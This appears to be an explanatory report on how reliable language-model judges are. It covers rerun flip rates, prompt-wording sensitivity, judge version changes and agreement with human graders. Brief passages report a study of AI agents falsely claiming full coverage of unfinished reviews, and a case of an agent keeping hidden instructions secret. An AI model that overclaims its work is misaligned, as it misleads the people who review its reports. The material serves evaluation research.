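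The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard. Its verdict never changed on 87.5% of the items. On the other 12.5%, the conditional flip rate was 39.6%, fairly close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

The MT-Bench column below shows how often two runs disagreed about which of two models scored higher on a question, or whether the models tied.

| Judge | Arena-Hard flip rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2 flip rate (%) | MT-Bench flip rate (%) | Conditional flip rate, Arena-Hard (%) |
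|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94 | 5.29 | 5.39 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16 | 9.71 | 12.15 | 37.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57 | not completed | 14.71 | 39.8 |

On the two comparison benchmarks, the flip rates range from 0.13% to almost 10%, but the conditional flip rates are all similar. The judges differ much more in how many items they give inconsistent verdicts on than in how evenly their verdicts split on those items.

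Haiku may be less stable than it looks, because Ayyagari did not turn off caching, which lets a provider return a stored reply to a repeated request. Cached replies would lower the measured flip rates, perhaps more for one judge than for another. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, 128 tokens, and a larger one could make it more or less stable.

Despite these flips, Gemini's overall ranking of the models barely changed. The top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs, and no model switched from beating the reference answers overall to losing to them. The ranking is stable because it averages verdicts over hundreds of prompts. If every verdict is a win or a loss, the variance between runs is half the flip rate, or about 0.025 per verdict. The average of 500 verdicts then has a standard error of √(0.025/500) = 0.007, so a rerun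 typically changes a model's win rate by less than one percentage point.

Two models whose scores are closer than that can still swap ranks between runs. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini gave Llama 4 Maverick a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B one of 39.3%, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs. Rankings from the Sonnet judges changed more. The top three models that Sonnet 4.5 ranked on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs, though no judge ever changed its top model.

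Ayyagari also tested whether neighbouring ranks would keep their order on a different set of prompts, which he simulated by repeatedly drawing prompts at random from the benchmark, with replacement, and using one run for each. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs kept their order in fewer than 95% of the draws, as did four of nine on AlpacaEval 2.

The choice of prompts contributed more to this than the judge's inconsistency did. When Ayyagari averaged the ten runs for each prompt, which approximates a perfectly consistent judge, the counts were still six and four. For a model that wins half its comparisons, the choice of prompts gives the win rate a standard error of about √(0.25/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, roughly three times the noise from rerunning the judge. Adding prompts will therefore do more to separate two close models on a leaderboard than rerunning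 the judge.

### Why temperature zero still gives different outputs

At temperature zero, a model should produce the same text every time if its probabilities stay exactly the same. On a shared cloud service they often vary, and Ayyagari lists three likely causes from earlier research.

Rounding is one reason a score can change when nothing relevant does. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition.

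Another possible cause is that many large models send each token through only a few of their numerous "experts", and other requests in the same batch can affect which ones. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware. Customers can't see any of this, and Ayyagari's experiments don't show how much each cause contributes.

A tiny difference in probability changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But once the model picks a different token, everything it writes afterwards can change too. If a judge writes a long analysis before the score, that analysis will contain many of these near-ties.

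The effect is easiest to see in decision models, which return a choice and a probability. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 pairs of answers to five such models twice. One model returned identical probabilities both times. The probabilities from the other four moved by an average of 0.007 to 0.039, but the choice changed in only 2 of the 250 comparisons. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, every yes/no verdict that changed over five runs had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. With such a judge, a program can pick out the unstable verdicts without reruns.

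### How many runs a stable majority needs

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The answers were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and the temperature was the default of 1.

His flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with the majority, so the item above with seven wins and three losses would have a flip rate of 30% instead of 47%. The average flip rate over the two judges was 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one and 6% for the other. As in Ayyagari's results, a minority of the items caused most of the instability. At temperature zero, the average fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

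To find out how many runs are enough, Yagubyan drew smaller sets of runs at random and compared their majority verdict with that of all 50:

| Questions | Runs needed for a 90% match | Runs needed for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with an average flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with an average flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Rerunning alone probably causes less disagreement than this suggests, because the order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so any position bias adds to the disagreement.

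The number of runs needed depends mostly on how evenly a judge's verdicts are split. If each run independently has a 90% chance of giving the majority verdict, the majority of three runs will match that verdict more than 95% of the time. Reaching the same reliability takes seven runs at 80%, about 15 at 70%, about 65 at 60% and roughly 270 at 55%. A judge that splits 55 to 45 has no clear preference, so it makes more sense to record a tie or ask a person than to add more runs.

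Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs, and Ayyagari at least five. For decisions about single items, it is sensible to run every item five times, then do more runs only for the items whose results differ. This will miss a few unstable items, since an item with a 70–30 split gives the same result in all five runs about 17% of the time.

Newer judges can do much better when the categories are distinct. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had left part of a review unfinished. It decided whether the agent's report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed full coverage. Over eight identical runs, the verdict was unanimous in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most disagreements were between leaving the gap out and falsely claiming full coverage, which can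 be hard to tell apart when a report is vaguely worded. Both the judge and the task differ from Yagubyan's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the newer model.

### Rewording the prompt

Yagubyan also wrote a second prompt with the same purpose and tested it on ten of the questions, running each prompt 20 times with each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. But the second prompt added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a rewording. On the closest questions, the majority might also have changed if he had repeated the first prompt.

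*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests much smaller changes. The researchers made three variants of each grading prompt. One had typing errors in five words, one had three extra line breaks, and one had synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Seven judges scored the same texts with the original and all three variants.

The analysis borrows a method from educational testing called the graded response model. In a school test, the model estimates each pupil's ability and how each question measures it. Here the graded texts take the place of the pupils, and the versions of the prompt take the place of the questions. The probability that text $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ under prompt version $p$ is

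$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\big)}$$

The quality of the text, $\theta_j$, is the same for all four versions of the prompt. It is estimated from the scores, so it measures quality by this judge's standard. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring at least $k$. The discrimination $\alpha_p$ is how sharply that chance rises with quality around the threshold.

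Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, the threshold for a 4 is 0.5 and the threshold for a 5 is 1.5. A summary with a quality of 1.5 then has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 of getting at least a 4 and 0.50 of getting a 5. It therefore gets exactly 4 with probability 0.38, and 3 or less with probability 0.12. If replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym raises the threshold for a 4 to 1.0, the probability of getting at least a 4 drops to 0.73, although the summary is the same.

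After fitting the model, the researchers compute two measures of consistency:

$$C_V = \frac{\sigma_V}{\mu_V} \qquad\qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma_j^2]}$$

The first, $C_V$, shows whether a score is equally precise under every version of the prompt. For each version, the researchers group the texts by score, measure how much the estimated quality varies within each group, and average the results. $C_V$ is the standard deviation of the four averages, $\sigma_V$, divided by their mean, $\mu_V$. If the averages are 0.27, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.33, $C_V$ is about 0.07. The researchers accept values up to 0.10.

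The second, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between the texts. The rest is uncertainty in the estimates, $\sigma_j^2$. A judge needs a $\rho$ of at least 0.70 to pass. A low $\rho$ means that the scores don't distinguish the texts well, however the prompt is worded.

These judges passed both tests on SummEval, the collection of graded summaries:

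| Quality of the summary | Judges that passed |
|---|---|
| Relevance | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B |
| Consistency with the source | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout |
| Fluency | GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B |
| Coherence | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

No judge passed on all four qualities. GPT-4o-mini did very well on relevance, with a $C_V$ of 0.04, but its $C_V$ on consistency was 0.92, so a good result on one criterion is little evidence of a good result on another. GPT-4o also passed on three criteria for chatbot replies, including helpfulness. All seven judges failed on whether a reply was understandable, because $\rho$ was never above 0.53. That criterion allows only two scores, and if nearly every reply is understandable, a judge has few differences to detect.

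The judges failed every test that involved rating images. Their $\rho$ was high, between 0.80 and 0.96, but their $C_V$ ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

$C_V$ doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores, though. Suppose a synonym makes a judge score every text one point lower, so that 5s become 4s, 4s become 3s and 3s become 2s. Each group still contains the same texts, so the variation within the groups doesn't change and $C_V$ is zero. The shift would appear in the thresholds $\beta$, but $C_V$ doesn't use them. Anyone who uses a pass mark should also compare the average scores under each wording. The test also doesn't rerun the original prompt, so some of the variation attributed to wording may be rerun noise.

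For chatbot replies, the researchers found that more detailed instructions often made the scores less sensitive to wording. GPT-4o's $C_V$ for how natural a reply sounds fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned in writing. Written reasoning didn't help every judge, however. Adding it to the detailed instructions raised Llama 4 Scout's $C_V$ for coherence from 0.25 to 0.53.

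Changing the scale from three points to five mostly affected $\rho$. For naturalness, GPT-4o's $\rho$ rose from 0.57 to 0.95. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further improvement.

### A new model version

Replacing the judge with a newer version can change scores far more than rerunning it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, built a rubric for grading peer reviews of machine-learning papers. The judge labels each review as mostly impressions, mostly explicit analysis, a mixture of the two, or no evaluation at all. It also scores the quality of the reasoning from 1 to 5. To check the ratings, the researchers had several models grade the same 100 reviews with the same prompt:

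| Comparison | Same label (%) | Cohen's kappa for the label | Krippendorff's alpha for the reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run twice | 84 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 71 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The older Claude model agreed much better with a competitor's model than with its successor, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often labelled short reviews as containing no evaluation. The two Claude versions are several releases apart, so a smaller upgrade might reduce agreement less. The figures exclude 15 to 24 of the 100 reviews because some outputs contained invalid JSON.

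All 3,563 ratings in the main study came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the repeatability test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The kappa of 0.77 therefore shows that the rubric can produce stable labels with that model, but not that the published ratings are equally stable.

In an earlier check, a change to the prompt between the two sets of ratings had lowered kappa to 0.09, which would suggest that the labels were almost random. When Chen and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, kappa rose to 0.77. A project can easily make this mistake if it saves its scores but not the exact prompt and model version behind each one.

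Ayyagari compared two judge versions that are closer together, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The two versions ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard in opposite orders, roughly twice as many as two runs of the same version typically did. On MT-Bench, the average score fell from 8.33 out of 10 with Sonnet 4.5 to 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6. A team that made this upgrade between two tests would see its models' average score drop by about 0.7 points, even if the models gave exactly the same answers.

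Replacing the judge with a different company's model also changes scores more than rerunning the same judge. In *MÖVE*, the standard deviation of scores across three judge models was two to four times as large as across ten runs of GPT-4o-mini, partly because the judges applied different standards. When checking an answer against its source, GPT-4o-mini required the source to state a causal link, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted one that it could infer.

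A project can't always keep using the same model version. Ayyagari had planned to include an older Gemini Pro model, but it became unavailable on the platform during the study. The model name a program requests may also be an alias that the provider later points to a newer version.

Before switching to a new version of the judge, a team can have the old and new versions grade the same hundred or so items, and run the old one twice to see how much disagreement is noise. If scores differ much more between versions than between the two runs of the old one, the team shouldn't put the old and new scores on one graph. If it saved the old outputs, it can regrade them with the new judge.

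### Superficial changes to the graded text

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness tests how scores respond to changes in the graded text. A language model rewrites each text in ways that should not affect the score, such as adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, paraphrasing, or changing the length but not the facts. Another test submits identical copies. The harness also makes changes that should affect the verdict, such as rewriting a harmless answer so that it breaks the rules. A second model checks the rewritten texts, and a person can edit or reject them.

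Dev and colleagues tried the harness on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges scored student essays from 1 to 6 and gave yes/no verdicts on answers from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often the score or verdict was the expected one, averaged over the four judges:

| Change to the text | Essays (%) | HarmBench (%) | FORTRESS (%) |
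|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Layout, three kinds | 35.0 to 52.5 | 50.0 to 61.7 | 72.5 to 82.5 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter | 47.5 | not reported | 72.5 |
| Rewritten to reverse the right verdict | not tested | 63.3 | 50.0 |

The first row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes of layout do more harm than changes of wording. The percentages show how often a judge gave the expected score, so they also include errors unrelated to the alteration. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of the unaltered copies, and did better on the paraphrases and on two of the three layout changes. Layout changes did lower the figure on HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did more harm than any layout change.

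Each test also used only about ten items, so one item can move a judge's result by about ten percentage points. The clearest finding is that the judges gave the expected score much less often on the essays than on the safety benchmarks. That is partly because the essays have six possible scores instead of two, and a 4 in place of a 5 counts as a complete miss. On unaltered copies of the essays, the judges were off by an average of 0.4 to 1.1 points.

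To isolate the effect of an alteration, one would compare each judge's score for the altered text with its score for the original, then subtract the changes that occur between two identical runs. The reversed-scale experiment in an earlier section used this kind of baseline.

The last row of the table shows whether verdicts change when they should. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the right verdict on only half of the answers that had been rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict.

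The harness can also edit records of AI agents at work. Dev and colleagues tested this on 16 records with an added violation of the rubric and 16 edited to satisfy it. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 for this test because Sonnet's written reasoning often didn't match its score. Opus caught 11 of the 16 violations, while each of the other three judges caught 14. Gemini made more mistakes in the other direction and wrongly failed 4 of the 16 acceptable records. Safety training often held back the model that wrote the violations, so a person had to edit 14 of the 16 records with violations.

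## Whether judge models agree with human graders

A judge model can give stable scores that differ from the ones people would give. Disagreement among human graders limits how closely a judge can match them, because no single score can match two graders who disagree.

### How well people agree with each other

In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement on written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. Their judge, the Brazilian language model Sabiá-4, checked each answer against yes/no criteria drawn from the official answer. In one example, students must explain what the molecule ATP does when a muscle contracts. An answer earns a third of the marks each for saying that ATP supplies energy, naming the proteins actin and myosin, and mentioning that the bridges between them detach.

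Two people applied the same criteria to a sample of answers from five models, which gave 200 verdicts to compare:

| Graders | Same verdict (%) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 94.5 | 0.82 |
| First person and the judge | 89.5 | 0.69 |
| Second person and the judge | 87.0 | 0.64 |

The two human graders disagreed with each other on 11 verdicts, while the judge disagreed with one of them on 21 and the other on 26. In most of its errors, the judge accepted an answer that the human grader had rejected. Agreement on new answers may be lower, because the researchers had refined the judge's prompt by studying its disagreements with human graders.

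Sometimes a judge model agrees with a person more closely than two people agree with each other. In *MetroLLM-Bench*, Hendriks (2026) tested language models as the software of a public transport ticket machine. Hendriks, a second person and an automated scorer that relied mostly on Claude Haiku 4.5 each rated aspects of 100 responses as 0, 1 or 2. The weighted kappa was 0.53 between the scorer and Hendriks, and 0.25 between Hendriks and the second person.

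This doesn't show that the scorer was as good as a person. Its kappa with the second person was 0.02, even though they gave the same score 69% of the time. The second person gave full marks to 89 of the 100 responses, and kappa tends to be low when one score dominates. A weighted relative of Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, was between 0.81 and 0.89 for all three pairs. The kappas are also imprecise, since the 95% interval for the kappa between the two people runs from 0.02 to 0.46. Hendriks also designed the benchmark, and so probably understood its criteria as they were meant in the scorer's prompt.

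In three cases, both human graders disagreed with the judge for the same reason. The ticket machine's instructions prohibited scenic routes, but the model offered one to a passenger who wanted it. The judge took off points for breaking the rule, while they gave credit because the route was valid and went to the right station. It was unclear from the criterion whether obeying the instructions mattered more than helping the passenger, so adding human graders wouldn't have settled which score was right.

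### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity*, the study of 21 judges mentioned in the first section, covers about 541,000 judgements. It compares the judges with reference labels on three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench's labels record which answer people preferred. JudgeBench's labels record which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The table shows Cohen's kappa for six of the judges:

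| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

On MT-Bench, the best and worst of the 21 judges differ by only 0.135, compared with 0.604 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A team that chose its judge by MT-Bench might therefore pick Llama over GPT-5.4 and use it to check answers to problems it can't solve itself.

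The judges scored similarly on MT-Bench, matching the human labels 79% to 85% of the time with ties left out. Disagreement among the human graders probably helps explain this. Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with each other 81% of the time on that benchmark, so a stronger judge had little room to do better.

In the study of the 21 judges, kappa on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. The study attributes this gap to chance agreement, but chance would explain only about 8 of the 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro if its verdicts and the human ones were spread evenly over "first", "second" and "tie". Chance agreement would then be 1/3, and the model's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.77, whereas the reported kappa is 0.511.

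Ties probably account for most of the rest of the gap. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. A judge that picks a winner in those comparisons lowers its kappa but not its raw agreement. On RewardBench, which has no ties in its labels, the average gap is about 10 points, close to what kappa's correction for chance would produce.

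The study also showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders. A judge with no position bias would pick the answer shown first half the time, apart from ties. Qwen 3 8B deviated from that by 19.2 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. Yet both were extremely repeatable, with test–retest reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as Flash, had a position bias of only 0.2 points.

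The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these judges may behave differently in normal use. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements but reveals order bias without any human labels.

### Repeatable scores that people don't share

Pointwise judges can also give consistent scores that disagree with people's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges running on local hardware scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, using a rubric that described five score bands. Nine people scored the same answers.

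| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score in all three runs (%) | 97.3 | 92.3 |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score (points) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average amount above the human score (points) | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Subtracting 23 points from each of Llama's scores would bring their average down to the human graders' average, but the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be 0.275. It is low because the two sets rank the answers differently.

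Disagreement among the human graders can't explain these results, because the average correlation between two of them was 0.967. That is remarkably high for independent graders of open-ended answers, possibly because the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters. If most were clearly wrong and a few were clearly right, they would have been easy to grade. Both judges are small models from 2024, so their correlations with the human graders are weak evidence of how well today's best models would agree with people.

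### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Running several judge models and trusting the scores they agree on is cheaper than collecting human grades, but the judges may agree because they are making the same mistake. Shared mistakes are likely, because language models learn from overlapping collections of text and go through similar training. Disagreement does reveal an error, since two different scores for the same summary cannot both be right by a single standard.

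Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five judge models and three people rated 1,182 answers for three qualities. The researchers then calculated the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people:

| Quality | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
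|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |

On task quality, which concerns requirements that a grader can verify, judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement (0.418/0.474). On linguistic acceptability, they reached only 58%, even though two judges agreed with each other as well as two people did. Comparing only those last two agreement figures could easily lead someone to conclude that the judges were as good as people.

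Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations (invented content) as a subjective quality. This is debatable, since a claim is either true or false, but the correlation of 0.364 between human graders shows that they found it hard to agree on hallucinations.

The "geometry" in the title is a way to picture these results. Take one grader's scores, subtract their average, and treat the list as an arrow with one coordinate for each answer. For two such arrows with a positive correlation $r$, the angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

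$$\cos\theta = r$$

The angle between two sets of scores is 0° when they have identical rankings with the same relative gaps, and 90° when they are unrelated. For linguistic acceptability, the average judge model was 75.4° from the mean of two people's scores, while the third person was 64.4° from it. For task quality, the angles were 60.7° and 56.4°. Judges' scores can be close to each other and still far from human scores. In the paper, averaging more judges moved the result toward what the judges had in common rather than toward the human scores.

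The researchers compared both the judge and the third person with the mean of the same two people because an average of several people's scores contains less noise than one person's scores, which makes it easier to agree with. On task quality, the judges' correlation with individual people was 0.418, but their correlation with the average of all three people was 0.519. Comparing 0.519 with the 0.474 correlation between individual people could make judges appear to outperform humans only because the judges had an easier target.

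The gap was larger on a set of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When judges and people chose the better of two answers, the average kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. The answers on which judges and people disagreed included some about whether patients could reach and afford care, and some about unnecessary treatment. Mukherjee and colleagues then trained three of the judges on human ratings. Training widened the spread of their scores from about a third of the human spread to about the same size, but raised their correlation with people only from 0.08 to 0.13.

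### Rewriting the clauses that divide judges

If judges disagree about a rubric, its wording may be ambiguous, and clearer wording might bring them closer to people. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this with a panel of five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure has four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric for each quality into small clauses.
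2. The five judges mark a set of practice items as passing or failing each clause.
3. A program finds the clauses on which pairs of judges disagree most often. It picks at most five for each quality and never more than half.
4. The editor rewrites these clauses after seeing the disputed items and the judges' reasons. If the judges unanimously passed some items and failed others, it can add those as examples.

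The judges then score new items with the edited rubric. Human grades play no part until the researchers check the result.

To test whether finding the disputed clauses had helped, the researchers made a control rubric. They randomly chose the same number of clauses from those the program had not picked, and had the same editor rewrite them with the same instructions and rule about examples. A comparison with the original rubric alone would not have been enough, because added examples and context can raise agreement on their own, as Huynh and colleagues saw with GPT-4o's essay scores.

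The table shows how the edited rubric changed agreement on news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot conversations:

| Material | Agreement among judges, compared with the original | Agreement among judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

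On SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069. The control did no better than the original, so almost none of that gain came from editing itself. Agreement with the experts did not detectably change, though the 95% interval for the change (−0.037 to +0.021) allows a small effect in either direction. None of the changes on the other two datasets met the standard the researchers set in advance.

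On all three datasets, judge models agreed with people slightly more with the control rubric than with the edited one. On SummEval, the rank correlation with the experts was 0.516 for the control rubric and 0.494 for the edited one. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that removing disagreements between judge models brings the models closer to people.

For example, suppose the judges of the library summary disagree about whether the wrong vote count is a minor detail, and the editor adds a rule that figures are always minor details. All five judges now give the summary a 4, but fact-checkers who think the story is about a divided council still give it a 2. The editor settled the dispute by choosing one reading, without any information about which reading people would choose. The list of disputed clauses is still useful if a person makes that choice.

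### Long answers and a model's own answers

Judges may also favour qualities unrelated to the rubric, such as length. *Reliability without Validity* measured the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and which answer the judge chose. The highest correlation among the 21 judges on MT-Bench was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers contrast this with work from 2023 that attributed 20% to 40% of the variance to length.

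These correlations are surprisingly small. Fuller answers are often better, so even a fair judge should choose the longer answer somewhat more often, and the way the study computed its measure may hide part of the effect. The result also covers only one pairwise prompt, and the researchers warn against applying it to other rubrics. RAND's small tests of pointwise verdicts gave mixed results for longer texts.

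Another suspected bias is self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. A judge may also give its own answers the highest scores because they are the best, so measuring self-preference requires human grades for both its answers and other models'. Suppose a judge gives its own summaries an average of 4.5 and another model's 4.0. If people give them 4.4 and 4.0, self-preference explains at most 0.1 points of the 0.5-point difference.

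Sabiá-4 wrote the criteria for *BLUEX v2*, judged the answers and was one of the 21 models tested. It scored 8.60 out of 10, behind the top model's 9.10. Santos and colleagues report no sign that it was more lenient towards any family of models. However, their human check has only about 40 verdicts for each of five models. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time, its error rate in a sample of 40 will typically vary by about five percentage points by chance, which could hide a modest preference.

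Self-preference doesn't seem to explain why judge models and human graders disagreed about the Indian-language answers. Mukherjee and colleagues checked for it, and their main pattern remained.

Judges from the same company may also share preferences. On all three datasets in *Agreement Without Alignment*, the three Claude judges agreed with each other more than three small judges from different companies did. The groups also differed in model size, so the shared company may not be the reason. Still, a panel of three Claude models probably provides less evidence than three independent judges would.

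### Essays and medical answers

Judge models come close to human graders on some kinds of work and are far behind on others, and both results occur with essays. No More Marking's judge models agreed with people about pairs of essays almost as often as people agree with each other, while the models that graded Brazil's ENEM essays marked weak ones too high and strong ones too low.

In medicine, HealthBench lets researchers compare judges with physicians on yes/no criteria, such as whether an answer tells the user to call for emergency help. *Agreement Without Alignment* used 1,000 of these physician-labelled items, about 800 of them for the final test, and left out cases where the physicians were evenly split. It reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The F1 score for "met" combines the fraction of a judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed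 with and the fraction of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. Because macro F1 weights both verdicts equally, a judge can't score well by always giving the more common one.

The panel's macro F1 (1 is perfect) was 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading prompt and 0.689 with the best of the other rubrics. The score with the official prompt was about 0.06 lower than with the benchmark's guidelines used as a plain rubric, even though judges using the official prompt are told to explain before giving a verdict. The judges ran with little or no built-in reasoning, so they may do better with more. Physicians also disagree with each other about these criteria, so a score near 1 is unrealistic.

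### The work of AI agents

AI agents' long reports, and the even longer records of their actions, are tiring for people to grade. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 yes/no decisions on whether a research report or a coding agent's record meets a single criterion. Two groups of people labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4% of the decisions (kappa 0.81). The researchers then rechecked the disagreements to produce the reference labels.

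The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on criteria the work met and its accuracy on criteria the work didn't meet. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Grader | Research reports (%) | Coding records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
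| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judge therefore matched people on research reports and came within about a point of them on coding records. The comparison may favour the people, because their labels became the reference wherever the two groups agreed.

Coding records are harder to judge partly because they are longer, averaging 49,400 tokens compared with 7,100 for the reports. They also contain failed attempts, repairs and changes of plan. To decide whether an agent always used a tool correctly, a judge has to find every use of that tool, and missing one can reverse the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on criteria about planning but only 72.1% on those about tools.

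In one case, based on a real record, an agent had secret instructions never to reveal passwords from a certain file or to mention this rule. When a user asked for a password, the agent refused and gave the rule as its reason. Under the grading criterion, the judge had to decide whether the agent had kept its instructions hidden. The judge answered yes because the agent had refused, apparently confusing correctly withholding the password with hiding the instructions.

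### Research proposals

Research proposals are much harder to grade, because nobody has yet done the research that would show which ones are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals, so a judge's preference for its own writing could not favour one side of a pair.

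Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The researchers initially agreed so little that the team had to filter their preferences to get a usable test:

| Preferences included | Agreement with other researchers (%) |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53 |
| All, after discussion | 49 |
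| Only those with strong confidence, after discussion | 68 |
| The final 92 pairs, with scores at least two points apart | 77 |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it did when researchers also said they were strongly confident. The 77% agreement figure is an estimate, because different people often scored the two proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

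The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, and the others did about as well as guessing. With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. When it scored proposals one at a time from 1 to 5, its scores ranked the preferred proposal higher in 58% of pairs, so pairwise and pointwise grading performed similarly here. Only Fable 5 improved in both formats when it had more room to reason. At low effort, it matched the researchers on 48% of pairs when comparing proposals and 46% when scoring them separately.

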